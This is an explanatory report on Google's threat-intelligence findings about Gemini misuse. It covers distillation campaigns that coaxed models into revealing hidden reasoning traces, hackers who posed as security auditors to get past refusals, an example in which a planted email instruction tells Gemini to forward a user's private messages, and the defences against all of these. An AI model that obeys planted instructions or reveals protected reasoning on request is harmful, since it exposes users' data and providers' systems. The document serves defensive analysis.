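Gemini usually shows users a summary of its reasoning. In GTIG's case study, the attackers tried to make it output its full reasoning trace by telling it to think in the main language of the user's question. GTIG doesn't explain how this instruction would reveal the full trace. The instruction can also be reasonable, since someone who asks a question in Turkish may want to read the reasoning in Turkish.

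Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) inferred the purpose from the wide variety of tasks in the prompts, which "suggests an attempt to replicate Gemini's reasoning ability" in languages other than English. This is plausible, because someone training a general model needs mathematics, law, programming and much else, while a Korean tax adviser would mostly ask about tax. A company deciding whether to buy Gemini for its Korean customers would also ask varied questions, as would academics comparing how well models reason in different languages, but they would rarely need 100,000 prompts. GTIG published only part of one instruction and none of the questions, so nobody outside Google can check the inference.

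GTIG says Google's systems recognised the attack in real time and "lowered the risk of this particular attack", protecting the internal traces, but it doesn't rule out that some full traces got out. The attackers presumably received ordinary answers and summaries, which they could use for training.

It isn't obvious how Google could recognise the attack in real time and still count over 100,000 prompts. Google may have let the prompts continue while protecting the traces, or found many of them later by searching its records. GTIG doesn't say how long the campaign lasted or how many accounts took part.

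The February report also names no company, researcher or country. In testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood cited GTIG's series when he said that all major US AI companies, including Google, had accused Chinese companies of distillation attacks. The February report does not support this, because it attributes the attempts only to private companies and researchers "globally". These could range from a large competitor to a doctoral student, and GTIG doesn't say how many were companies and how many were researchers.

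GTIG thinks distillation poses little risk to ordinary users because it doesn't expose their data or interrupt the service. The risk is to those who build or sell models, including smaller companies. For example, a competitor might copy a smaller company's model for analysing financial data.

### What 100,000 answers would cost and what they could teach

GTIG doesn't say what the campaign cost, but it is possible to make a rough estimate. Suppose that:

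- each question has 200 tokens, and each answer has 5,000 including the reasoning
- the provider charges $1.25 per million tokens of questions and $10 per million tokens of answers, roughly Google's price for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025
- the provider charges for all the reasoning, even if it shows only a summary.

The questions then contain 20 million tokens and cost $25. The answers contain 500 million tokens and cost $5,000, which many companies and some research groups could afford. If Google shows only 1,000 of the 5,000 tokens in each answer, the collector pays the same amount for a fifth of the text.

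Two projects from early 2025 show what people have done with smaller and larger collections of answers. The table uses the same length and price for all three collections.

| Collection | Examples | Tokens in answers | Cost of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | 1,000 | 5 million | $50 |
| Campaign against Gemini | 100,000 | 500 million | $5,000 |
| DeepSeek's distilled models | about 800,000 | 4 billion | $40,000 |

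The figure in the last row is too high, because about a quarter of the examples from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, were not reasoning tasks. DeepSeek also used its own R1 model as the teacher, so it paid no such bill.

For the s1 paper, Muennighoff and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 traces from an experimental Gemini model that still showed its reasoning. They used them to fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a freely available model, in 26 minutes on 16 chips. The model solved 8 of the 30 problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition before this training and 15 after it. They had selected the 1,000 traces from a set of 59,000 examples, and the model solved 16 problems when they trained it on the full set.

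The model can't have learned much mathematics from a thousand examples. It must already have had most of the ability it needed, and training on the traces got it to write longer solutions and check them. Adding the other 58,000 examples made almost no difference.

DeepSeek's much larger collection had a bigger effect. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on it scored 72.6% on the same competition, while a model of that size that DeepSeek trained through reinforcement learning alone scored 47%. A smaller model can thus improve more by training on a stronger model's answers than through reinforcement learning.

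In an older, less successful experiment, Gudibande and colleagues trained models on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output (*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, 2023). People liked the models' answers, but the models had mainly learned ChatGPT's style and hardly improved on tests of knowledge, programming and mathematics. They started out weaker than Qwen2.5 and were trained on answers without long reasoning traces, which probably explains much of the difference in results.

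Judging by these results, 100,000 wide-ranging traces in, say, Korean would probably most help a model that already knows Korean and the subjects but reasons badly in the language. The model could learn how to lay out a solution, when to check it and how to do the kinds of tasks common in the collection. It could not learn facts that none of the answers contain, so if nobody asked Gemini about Korean inheritance law, the model would know no more about it than before.

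The answers also don't contain Gemini's parameters, its training data or the methods Google would use to build a better version. Anyone who relies on copying therefore has to collect new answers to keep up when the original model improves. Anthropic saw MiniMax, a Chinese company, redirect nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* calls the benefits of distillation "very jagged". A lab with no training process of its own for a skill can improve enormously by distilling data from the best model at that skill. But most distillation just uses a model to clean up data the lab already has.

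### Defences and what they cost

Summarising the reasoning traces is the simplest protection, but it also withholds information from honest users. O'Shei, who writes about software, objects that users pay for the reasoning and need it to supervise agents. For example, an agent told to tidy a database might begin to reason that it should delete the backups. Someone who can read the full trace may stop it in time, but a short summary may leave that reasoning out.

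Summaries also don't stop anyone from asking for the reasoning in another way. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had Claude imagine and write out the reasoning behind a finished answer. A student model can learn from this worked solution even though it is not Claude's original trace.

By autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had added stronger protections. Anthropic stopped new API accounts from editing Claude's earlier turns, because attackers had used repeated edits to extract its reasoning. It also kept older models from reading newer models' traces and added classifiers to detect extraction attempts. 许 reports that Anthropic started charging again for blocked requests on 24 September, which makes repeated attempts more expensive. OpenAI's API drops the protected reasoning when someone edits an earlier message, and classifiers check for reasoning that leaks into the requests its models send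 to outside tools.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates from early evidence that the measures cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. O'Shei reports that when OpenAI's own staff attacked its models in a test, they extracted reasoning from earlier prompts in 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra.

Both companies measured their own success, and Anthropic can't count extraction that it doesn't notice. Even a large reduction may leave enough traces to be useful. A collector who would have got 100,000 full traces would still have 1,000 after a 99% cut, as many as the s1 team used, although that team chose its examples carefully from a larger set. At a 0.2% success rate, an attacker who made 100,000 independent attempts would succeed about 200 times, though the company would probably close the attacker's accounts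 first.

Anthropic has acknowledged drawbacks to its countermeasures. It warned developers that programs which rewrite earlier turns of a conversation, for example to shorten it, might need changes. According to 许, it also gave up what it called meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens' worth of requests.

Its classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests. But extraction attempts may be even rarer, so the classifiers could still flag more harmless requests than real attempts. If 100 out of a million requests were extraction attempts, a classifier that caught all of them and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest would also stop about 1,000 harmless requests.

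Monitoring can detect patterns that no single request would reveal. Anthropic looks for large volumes of similar prompts that target one skill and arrive from many accounts at once. Collectors respond by spreading their requests across accounts. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts and mixed the collectors' requests with those of unrelated customers. Divided evenly among 20,000 accounts, the 100,000 prompts in Google's report would come to five per account. The company then has to notice what the accounts share, such as a payment method or the timing of their requests.

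A company can also try to make the collected answers bad training material. GTIG mentions real-time defences that "can degrade student model performance", but doesn't explain how they work, how often Google uses them or whether it used them in this campaign. Withholding the method is understandable, since publishing it would help attackers avoid it, but readers can't judge the claim without more detail.

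Savani and colleagues proposed one defense in *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025). Before the model being copied chooses a token, their method estimates how much each candidate would harm a model trained on it, and raises the scores of the more harmful ones. The defender doesn't have the attacker's model, so it makes the estimate with a substitute model. A stronger adjustment harms the attacker's model more but also makes the original model's answers worse for everyone.

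A later paper, *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026), found that some defences against such copying seem to work right after distillation but fail once the attacker trains the student model further.

Secretly worse answers would also be a problem for any honest customer whom Google mistook for a collector. A customer who is refused knows that something is wrong, but one who gets a subtly altered answer may use it in a legal document or a hospital's software. In June 2026, Anthropic announced hidden limits on Claude's help with some AI development work, which it estimated would affect about 0.03% of traffic (quoted in Willison, 2026). It kept its interventions against distillation visible at the time. GTIG doesn't say whether Google's interventions are visible.

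### The dispute over "theft"

GTIG calls distillation attacks "a method of intellectual property theft" and says they violate Google's terms of service. The second claim is easier to defend. Google can forbid customers to train competing models on Gemini's answers, close the accounts of those who do, and sue them for breach of contract. But breach of contract is not theft, and someone who bought access through a reseller may never have agreed to the terms.

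Copyright is a doubtful basis for calling this copying "theft", because US law requires a human author and text that Gemini writes by itself may not belong to anyone. Trade secret law fits the hidden traces better than the answers, because Google takes steps to keep the traces secret but shows the answers to anyone who asks. US law allows people to discover a trade secret through reverse engineering, but not through misrepresentation. A court might therefore treat a researcher who used an account in their own name differently from a company that opened thousands of false ones.

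Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) calls Google's position "somewhat loaded", since Google built Gemini from material it scraped from the internet without permission. The article also cites a 2023 report that people had accused the team behind Bard, Google's earlier chatbot, of training it on ChatGPT conversations users had posted on a public website. Jacob Devlin, a senior researcher, warned Google's leaders that this broke OpenAI's terms, then left for OpenAI. Google denied the accusation but reportedly stopped using the conversations.

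Google could reply that its customers accept its terms before they use Gemini, while many web publishers have no contract with anyone who reads their pages. It could also point out that a distiller aims to build a competing product. But publishers make the same complaint about AI companies, whose chatbots answer questions that used to bring readers to the publishers' websites. If Google thinks competition makes copying worse, it can hardly dismiss the publishers' complaint.

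The courts haven't settled this either. In 2025, one US federal judge ruled that Anthropic could train its models on books it had bought, but did not approve its keeping a library of pirated ones. Another ruled against a company that had used a legal publisher's material to build a competing research tool. Neither case was about training one language model on another's answers.

The objection shows that "theft" is a contested description. "Unauthorised copying" would describe the same conduct without deciding the legal question. Fortune (2026) raised a similar issue about Anthropic's accusations, namely where theft ends and standard industry practice begins. The objection doesn't oblige Google to tolerate distillation, since a company may protect its service even if it once treated others unfairly.

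### OpenAI's and Anthropic's accusations

OpenAI sent a memo to the US House committee on competition with China on 12 February, the same day Google published its report. In the memo, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of US laboratories, according to Taipei Times (2026). The News quotes OpenAI as saying that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had used third-party routers to hide where their requests came from, and that the employees had written programs to collect answers for distillation. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

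On 23 February, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies allegedly got access through resellers.

| Accuser | Accused | Reported scale | Main target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Nobody by name | Over 100,000 prompts in one campaign | Reasoning in languages other than English |
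| OpenAI | DeepSeek | No figure in the press accounts | Answers for training DeepSeek's next models |
| Anthropic | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges | Reasoning, grading, politically safe answers |
| Anthropic | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million exchanges | Agents, tool use, programming, image analysis |
| Anthropic | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges | Programming with agents, use of tools |

The campaign Google reported was therefore about as large as the one Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek, and less than a hundredth the size of the one it attributed to MiniMax. But an exchange can be a one-line question or a long programming task, so the number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much each student model learned.

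Anthropic gave much more evidence than Google about who was responsible. It said that it had traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers through data about their requests, and that the data for Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of senior staff. It also compared the timing of MiniMax's requests with the company's published product plans. Outsiders still can't check most of this, but the companies Anthropic named can at least dispute it, which Google's unnamed "private sector entities" can't do.

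Anthropic was also making a political argument. It supports US limits on exporting advanced chips to China, and argued that distillation makes those limits look less effective than they are by letting Chinese laboratories catch up in another way. Even if the campaigns took place as Anthropic described, they could have contributed less to Chinese models than Anthropic's argument depends on.

By September, Anthropic was reporting far larger numbers. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026), Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges from May to July to campaigns associated with Alibaba, and over 23 million to Moonshot. It attributed 12.1 million to DeepSeek in 14 days of July, or over 860,000 a day. At that rate, DeepSeek would have taken little more than four hours to reach the total Anthropic had reported for it in February. Better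 detection may account for part of the increase.

OpenAI also stopped a campaign that had begun in early July. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* explains that the operators manipulated the company's models into reproducing hidden reasoning, but had not broken its encryption or accessed stored conversations.

### Action by the US government

Members of the US House introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on 15 April 2026. The bill would require the government to assess such attempts to copy AI models and publish a list of those responsible, and would authorise sanctions against them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it a week later, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*.

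The next day the White House released a memo by Michael Kratsios, who advises the president on science and technology. Kratsios blamed deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns on foreign organisations, most of them in China, PBS (2026) reports. The government promised to share intelligence with US AI companies and explore ways to hold the collectors accountable, according to The Next Web's *White House accuses China of industrial-scale AI model distillation*.

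In September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI in a joint advisory on distillation. The advisory listed Gemini among the targets, along with Claude, GPT and Grok, but did not connect any of the six companies to the campaign GTIG described in February. The agencies also advised AI companies to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation.

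The agencies believe the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. This is compatible with GTIG's statement that it saw no state-backed group attack an AI model directly. A government can know what its companies are doing without having ordered it, and the statement covers only 2025 and the hacking groups GTIG tracks.

The advisory's timeline is hard to reconcile with the release dates of the models it lists. It says DeepSeek used these models to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later in 2025. DeepSeek had first released both R1 and V3 by January 2025, before several of the other listed models existed. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, or combined evidence from different periods. Either way, the list can't show which models DeepSeek used to train the original R1.

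The agencies also call distillation the "critical core" of the Chinese companies' development, and describe DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million as misleading because it leaves out the cost of the distilled data. The fees for collecting the answers may have been small by comparison, since 800,000 long answers would cost about $40,000 by the earlier estimate. DeepSeek would have saved the much larger cost of developing the teacher model. How much it saved depends on how much of its models' ability came from the answers, which can't be determined from the number of requests.

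China's Ministry of Commerce called the US claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the United States had not put any Chinese laboratory on its Entity List over distillation. The list restricts exports to foreign companies. On 15 November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging the government to use the list in this way and Congress to pass the bill. A public list of those responsible would need evidence against particular companies, and Google's February report contains none.

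## What Google did to stop the misuse and how far it can work

Google's defences against distillation protect its own product. Google also has several layers of defence to keep hackers from using Gemini against other people. Gemini can refuse a request, and classifiers can flag or block it. Investigators can work out who sent it, and Google can then close the sender's account and use the case to improve the earlier layers. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, a summary of the May 2026 findings, mentions classifiers, protections inside the model and disabling accounts.

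### Refusals and classifiers

Models are trained to decline certain requests, but whether they do depends on how they interpret the request, so hackers lie about their purpose. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) reported that the group UNC2814 had told Gemini to act as a senior security auditor. The group was looking for flaws in TP-Link's router software and in programs that transfer files between companies. APT31 had posed as a security researcher a few months earlier.

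A classifier is a separate model, so a pretext that gets Gemini to comply may not get past it. The classifier can check the request before Gemini answers, and the answer before the user sees it. GTIG wrote in February that the state-backed groups' activities had triggered Gemini's "safety responses", but gave no figures.

Neither layer has much evidence of misuse when the request is ordinary, such as UNC2970's questions about salaries or HONESTCUE's request for a program that downloads a file.

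### A white paper about a different threat

The February report refers readers to Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) for details of how Google protects Gemini. That is the announcement of a white paper, *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which mainly concerns a different threat.

In an indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that Gemini reads for someone else. For example, a user might ask Gemini to summarise new emails, one of which contains an instruction to forward the user's private messages to the attacker. Shi and colleagues assume that the attacker can't write the user's prompt, whereas the hackers in GTIG's report wrote their own prompts.

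One of Google's main remedies for prompt injection was to train Gemini on simulated attacks until it got better at ignoring the planted instruction and doing what the user had asked. This training doesn't help when the user is a hacker, because the harmful instructions come from the user.

Some of the paper's general lessons still apply. Shi and colleagues found that many defences that did well against a fixed set of attacks failed once the attacker adapted to them. They also found that models that are better at following instructions were sometimes easier to attack. The paper cites an academic consensus that training alone can't fully remove such weaknesses, and Google DeepMind says its goal is to make attacks harder and more expensive. That is a sensible goal for limiting hackers' use of Gemini too, since a safeguard can be worth having even if some hackers get past it.

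### Why a suspicious prompt is not enough

As with distillation, hostile requests are so rare that a classifier can flag more harmless requests than hostile ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Gemini receives a million innocuous-looking queries and 20 of them come from hackers preparing an attack. A classifier flags 99% of the hostile queries and clears 99% of the harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
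|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 19.8 | 0.2 | 20 |
| Harmless | 9,999.8 | 989,980.2 | 999,980 |
| All queries | 10,019.6 | 989,980.4 | 1,000,000 |

The probability that a flagged query is hostile is

19.8 / (19.8 + 9,999.8) ≈ 0.2%

or about one in 500. If Google blocked every flagged query, it would turn away about 10,000 harmless ones to stop 20. If employees spent two minutes on each flagged query instead, they would need 334 hours, or more than eight working weeks for one person. A classifier that cleared 99.99% of harmless queries would do much better, but five out of six flagged queries would still be harmless.

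Even 99% is optimistic for questions as ordinary as UNC2970's.

A second clue helps. Suppose investigators have a list of internet and email addresses that hackers have used before, and it matches 90% of the hostile queries and one in 10,000 of the harmless ones. Used alone, the list would pick out 18 hostile queries and about 100 harmless ones. Among the queries that the classifier has also flagged, it would pick out about 18 hostile queries and one harmless query. This assumes that errors from the two clues are independent, but an innocent security tester working on a network that hackers have also used could easily trigger both.

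### How investigators identify an account

GTIG starts from groups it already follows because it can compare their prompts with what it knows about their servers and behaviour. UNC6418's requests for email addresses became much stronger evidence when the group phished those addresses.

OpenAI uses similar clues. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a cluster of ChatGPT accounts whose users wanted help with phishing and scripts. Someone had registered at least one of them with an email address that hackers had reportedly also used for phishing. In another case, OpenAI (2025) linked accounts to Russian-speaking criminals who had posted evidence of their activities in a Telegram channel. It concluded that one operator was running several accounts through proxies, which hide where a connection comes from.

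These hackers made avoidable mistakes. Investigators have little to compare when someone registers with a new email address, uses a connection with no history and asks ordinary questions. A mistake can also expose much more than an account, as when TEMP.Zagros gave Gemini its server's address and encryption key. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes an influence operation whose members even had ChatGPT polish work reports that discussed how they kept the operation secure.

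The published cases therefore probably include too many careless hackers and too few careful ones.

### What a ban can and cannot do

In February, Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) reported disabling the "assets" of every state-backed group whose use of Gemini it described. That stops further requests, but the hackers keep the answers they already received. UNC6418 sent its phishing messages shortly after looking up the addresses. The order of GTIG's account suggests that Google acted only after seeing the messages. If so, the ban came too late for the people who received them. UNC795 had already been using Gemini several days a week, and APT45 had already sent thousands of prompts. Google stopped one Chinese group while it was still trying to design an automated attack framework, but stopping a group that early seems to have been unusual.

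Google may sometimes have a good reason to delay a ban, because a hacker who loses an account knows that someone has noticed and may move to new servers before investigators have found the old ones. GTIG doesn't say whether it ever waits for this reason.

After a ban, Google DeepMind uses the case to improve the classifiers and the model, so that Gemini will refuse similar requests. This should work best for something distinctive, such as the fixed wording of HONESTCUE's request. It helps much less against APT41's requests to explain an open-source tool, because a model that refused those would be little use to programmers.

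GTIG hasn't published a before-and-after test of these improvements, and in September 2026 it was still describing extensive misuse. According to SecurityWeek, RAVINE CASTLE, a Chinese group also called APT24, was using Gemini for tasks ranging from gathering intelligence to developing its attack capabilities and making propaganda. SecurityWeek also mentions APT42, which had used Gemini to find email addresses and translate. That description is so close to the one from February that GTIG may have been repeating the old case rather than reporting that APT42 had come back.

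### Safe Browsing, advertising and Play Protect

Google can also protect victims without identifying the hacker. It responded to the shared chatbot conversations with its advertising controls and Safe Browsing, which warns people before they open a dangerous web page. Both can work even when the conversation is on another company's site, but Google has to find each harmful link.

The public can help here, because anyone who opens a shared conversation can report it. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes user reports and automated detection as the company's two ways of finding violations. User reports are unlikely to help with UNC795's private requests, which nobody else would have seen.

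Google Play Protect checks Android apps for malware and is on by default on devices with Google Play Services. GTIG wrote in May that Play Protect protected users against known versions of PROMPTSPY, and that Google had found no apps containing it in its Play store. A new version could still get through until Google identifies it, and phones without Google's services don't have this protection. But Play Protect doesn't depend on Gemini, so it could still detect PROMPTSPY if the malware's developers switched to another company's model.

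### Pooled accounts

A ban costs a hacker little if another account is ready. In May, GTIG described two groups linked to China that were preparing for this:

- UNC6201 tried to use a public script that was said to register premium accounts automatically, get through the checks meant to stop bots and then cancel the subscription.
- UNC5673, which overlaps with TEMP.Hex and mainly targets governments in South and Southeast Asia, used software that combines several Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts into a shared pool.

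A group with a pool of accounts can spread its requests across them, as distillers do, so that no single account looks unusual. A group with 50 accounts loses only 2% of its capacity when Google closes one, and it never loses access if a script opens new accounts as fast as Google closes them.

Google therefore has to find the whole pool of accounts instead of individual ones. Google Threat Intelligence Group suggests that AI companies analyse network data associated with services that combine accounts. Finding the pool could expose all 50 accounts, so pooling is also a risk for the hackers. But honest developers use similar software to manage access to several models, so investigators would again need a second clue.

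GTIG doesn't report whether UNC6201's script worked or how long UNC5673's accounts lasted.

### Other companies' models and open-weight models

Hackers can also stop using Gemini, or use it for only part of their work. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that they may use different models at different points in an operation. The October 2025 edition describes an influence operation, probably Russian, that returned after OpenAI had acted against it. OpenAI found it using ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other models.

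A company can't ban hackers from an open-weight model they run on their own computers. exploit_agent already used local models alongside commercial ones, so its operator might have been able to continue, perhaps less successfully, if the AI companies had closed its accounts.

The law firm Mishcon de Reya warns in *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* that more sophisticated hackers may choose open-source models or other providers to avoid monitoring. A fall in detected misuse of Gemini could therefore mean that hackers had switched to other models rather than stopped using AI.

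Switching has drawbacks, however, or Xanthorox's seller would have had less reason to rely on commercial models. SecurityWeek expects hackers to "move, adapt and carry on" whatever Google does. That is probably true of state-backed groups with money and programmers. Bans may work better against people who have neither, but Google has published no evidence of this.

### What Google, OpenAI and Anthropic disclose

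Google's February summary, *Our new report details the latest ways threat actors are misusing AI*, says the company disabled accounts, but neither it nor the full report says how many. The full report also doesn't say how long the hackers had used Gemini before Google noticed or how many returned with new accounts.

The time to detection would be the most useful of these figures, because a group gains little from an account it loses after three prompts but may finish several tools if it keeps the account for three months. Google could reasonably object that exact times would show hackers how long they can expect to go undetected. A yearly total of bans would reveal much less to them, and Anthropic publishes ban totals every six months.

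| Company | Published figures | What the figures leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Google | No totals for bans | How many accounts it closed, how quickly, and how many hackers returned |
| OpenAI | Over 40 networks disrupted from February 2024 to October 2025 | How many accounts each network had |
| Anthropic | 690,000 accounts banned in the first half of 2025 and 1.45 million in the second | How many belonged to hackers |
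| Anthropic | 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse from March 2025 to March 2026, which it studied in detail | How long each was active before the ban |

The first of Anthropic's totals comes from Anthropic (2025) and covers every kind of violation, so it is a poor measure of hacking. The second comes from the website of No AI Lockout, a campaign for people who have lost access to their accounts, which quotes Anthropic's figures. Users appealed against 52,000 of the bans in the second half of 2025, and Anthropic reversed 1,700 of those (3.3%). The share of all bans that were mistaken may differ, since most users never appealed. Someone with a pool of accounts has no reason to appeal, and an innocent person may not bother.

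Anthropic found 832 accounts misusing AI through automated safeguards and its own investigations, then summarised what each user had done. Mishcon de Reya reports that 67.3% used AI to write malware and 6.5% used it to help move through compromised networks. Google describes particular state-backed groups in more detail, but publishes nothing that shows how common each kind of misuse is.

### Sharing information between companies

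A large pool of Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts may look small to each company because each sees only its own share. If the companies compared email addresses and network data, one company's discovery could help the others find the accounts on their own services.

AI companies already share some information about misuse. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists partners among its sources of leads, and Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says the company shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. OpenAI describes a similar practice. It also noticed that the phishing accounts overlapped with groups that two security companies, Proofpoint and Volexity, had already described in public. GTIG works with law enforcement, and it put technical traces from the February cases in a free collection for registered users.

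OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (June 2025) welcomes Google's and Anthropic's reports because they cover activity that OpenAI can't see. However, public reports often appear months after the activity, when a hacker may already have changed addresses. Direct warnings between companies could be much faster, but none of the three companies publishes how often it sends or acts on them. When GTIG described UNC5673's pool in May, it didn't say whether it had warned Anthropic and OpenAI about the accounts.

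## Whether AI will favour defenders over attackers

A hacker whose Gemini account is closed can turn to another model, and any flaws in the software they wanted to attack remain. Google therefore also uses AI to find and fix flaws before anyone exploits them, and has suggested that this could give defenders an advantage. The February report from Google Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) describes two of the tools without arguing for that claim. Big Sleep looks for flaws, and CodeMender repairs them.

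### Who made the claim

The claim appears in *Staying Ahead of the Shadows*, a white paper that Google launched at the Munich Security Conference the same week, according to Google's *How we're helping democracies stay ahead of digital threats*. In a passage about what it offers governments and armed forces, Google wrote that AI "can tilt the strategic advantage to defenders". Google claimed only that this is possible, and it had products to sell to its readers.

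Hultquist, GTIG's chief analyst, was less optimistic. In his newsletter of 18 February, he named the same two tools but did not predict who would win. He wrote that hackers' growing use of AI would "clearly represent a serious challenge" to companies' defenders.

Google's claims grew stronger during the year. In May, it said its work proved that AI "can also be a powerful tool for defenders", which few people would dispute. By July, Francis deSouza, who runs Google Cloud's security products, was writing in *How AI leverages deep context as the defender's advantage* (deSouza, 2026) that AI was already "delivering a decisive defender's advantage". The article promotes one of those products.

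### The long run and the transition

The security expert Bruce Schneier had made a more careful version of the argument in *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021). He expected AI that finds flaws to favour defence in the long run, because software companies could use it to check every program before release and fix the flaws. But he expected a dangerous transition, in which attackers could use the same AI on older programs still in use, many of which nobody can update.

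An AI model that is good at finding software flaws can help attackers at first and defenders later. Suppose a program has 100 flaws that the model can find, and its maker can repair ten a month. In the first month, an attacker with the same model has about 100 flaws to choose from and needs only one. After ten months, the maker has repaired them all and the attacker finds nothing.

Google's sentence about tilting the advantage doesn't specify a period, so it could be true of 2035 but not of 2026. The long-run forecast also depends on people removing flaws faster than they add new ones.

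### What defenders have that attackers lack

A company can give a model the source code of its own products, along with the designers' notes and a record of past mistakes. An outsider attacking a closed product usually has only the finished program, which is much harder to read. Defenders lose this advantage with open-source software, which anyone can inspect.

Defenders also know their own networks, which deSouza calls "deep context" and makes the centre of his argument. He argues that a company knows where its systems are, how they normally behave and which team is responsible for each, while an intruder has to probe from outside. If a scan finds 1,000 flaws, the defender's model can use this information to pick out the three on machines that face the internet and handle payments.

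DeSouza gives the example of the bank Morgan Stanley, which he says cut its average time to detect threats by 99.9%, from 45 minutes to 90 seconds or less. A fall from 45 minutes to 90 seconds is only 97%. The two figures may measure different things, but he doesn't explain the discrepancy.

AI companies can give defenders a head start by letting them use a new model first. Otto mentions Mythos, a model for cybersecurity that Anthropic released in April 2026. In November Anthropic offered Mythos's successor only to organisations that apply, and gave the public a version with stronger safeguards. A head start lasts until attackers get a model about as good, so its value depends on how many flaws defenders fix before then.

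Defenders' greatest advantage is that they can sometimes fix a flaw for everyone at once. When an online service repairs its own servers, all its customers are protected from the flaw, and outsiders get no new version of the program to study. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that cloud companies often fix AI-discovered flaws this way without entering them in the public catalogue. Some of the defenders' successes are therefore missing from the statistics.

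### How Big Sleep finds flaws

Google DeepMind developed Big Sleep with Project Zero, a Google team that searches for unknown flaws. Big Sleep is an agent whose language model has the tools a human researcher would use. It can browse a program's code, write and run short scripts, and use a debugger to see what happens inside the program at each step.

Project Zero's *From Naptime to Big Sleep* (2024) describes its first success, in the widely used database program SQLite:

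1. The researchers gave the agent a recent change to SQLite and asked it to look for related problems that might remain.
2. The model read the surrounding code and suspected that a certain kind of query would cause an error.
3. It ran SQLite with such a query, and the program crashed.
4. It used the crash to explain what had gone wrong.

SQLite used the number −1 to mark a special column. One function treated this as an ordinary position in a list and wrote data just before the start of the list, where it could overwrite something else. The test matters because a model can easily report a flaw that doesn't exist, and a crash is strong evidence that the flaw is real. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw on the day they received the report, before it appeared in an official release. The researchers then tried to find the same flaw by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of altered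 inputs, but had not found it after 150 hours of processor time.

exploit_agent, the attack system that GTIG described in November 2026, also starts from recent changes to software. It uses them to attack people who haven't installed a fix, while Big Sleep was looking for a mistake that the developers had missed.

In July 2025, Google Cloud said an AI agent had directly foiled an attempt to exploit a flaw, which it believed was the first time this had happened. GTIG had found signs that hackers were preparing to use an unknown flaw but couldn't tell which one, and Big Sleep located it, again in SQLite. This is better evidence for the defenders' case than finding a flaw nobody was about to use. But it depended on GTIG's knowledge of the hackers, which most companies don't have.

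A month later Google announced that Big Sleep had found 20 flaws in open-source programs. The number doesn't show how many false leads the agent followed, what the search cost or whether attackers would have found the same flaws.

### How CodeMender writes and checks patches

Finding a flaw helps users only after someone repairs it, and a careless repair can break the program or leave the cause untouched. Google DeepMind's *Introducing CodeMender* (2025) explains how its agent tries to avoid both:

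1. CodeMender uses a debugger and other analysis tools to trace the flaw to its cause.
2. It writes a change to the code.
3. It tests whether the flaw is gone and whether the program otherwise behaves as before. A separate model compares the old and new code and looks for unwanted effects.
4. If a check fails, CodeMender revises the change and tries again.
5. A human researcher reviews the result before Google sends it to the people who maintain the software.

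Finding the cause of a bug is often the hardest part of fixing it. In one of Google DeepMind's examples, a program wrote past the end of a block of memory because of a fault elsewhere in the code, in how it tracked nested elements in an XML file. A patch that only stopped the bad write might have left another route to the same problem.

By October 2025, after its first six months, CodeMender had contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects, some with as many as 4.5 million lines of code. By July 2026 Google was selling it as part of a larger security product that works inside programmers' own tools, according to deSouza, who gives no newer count of fixes.

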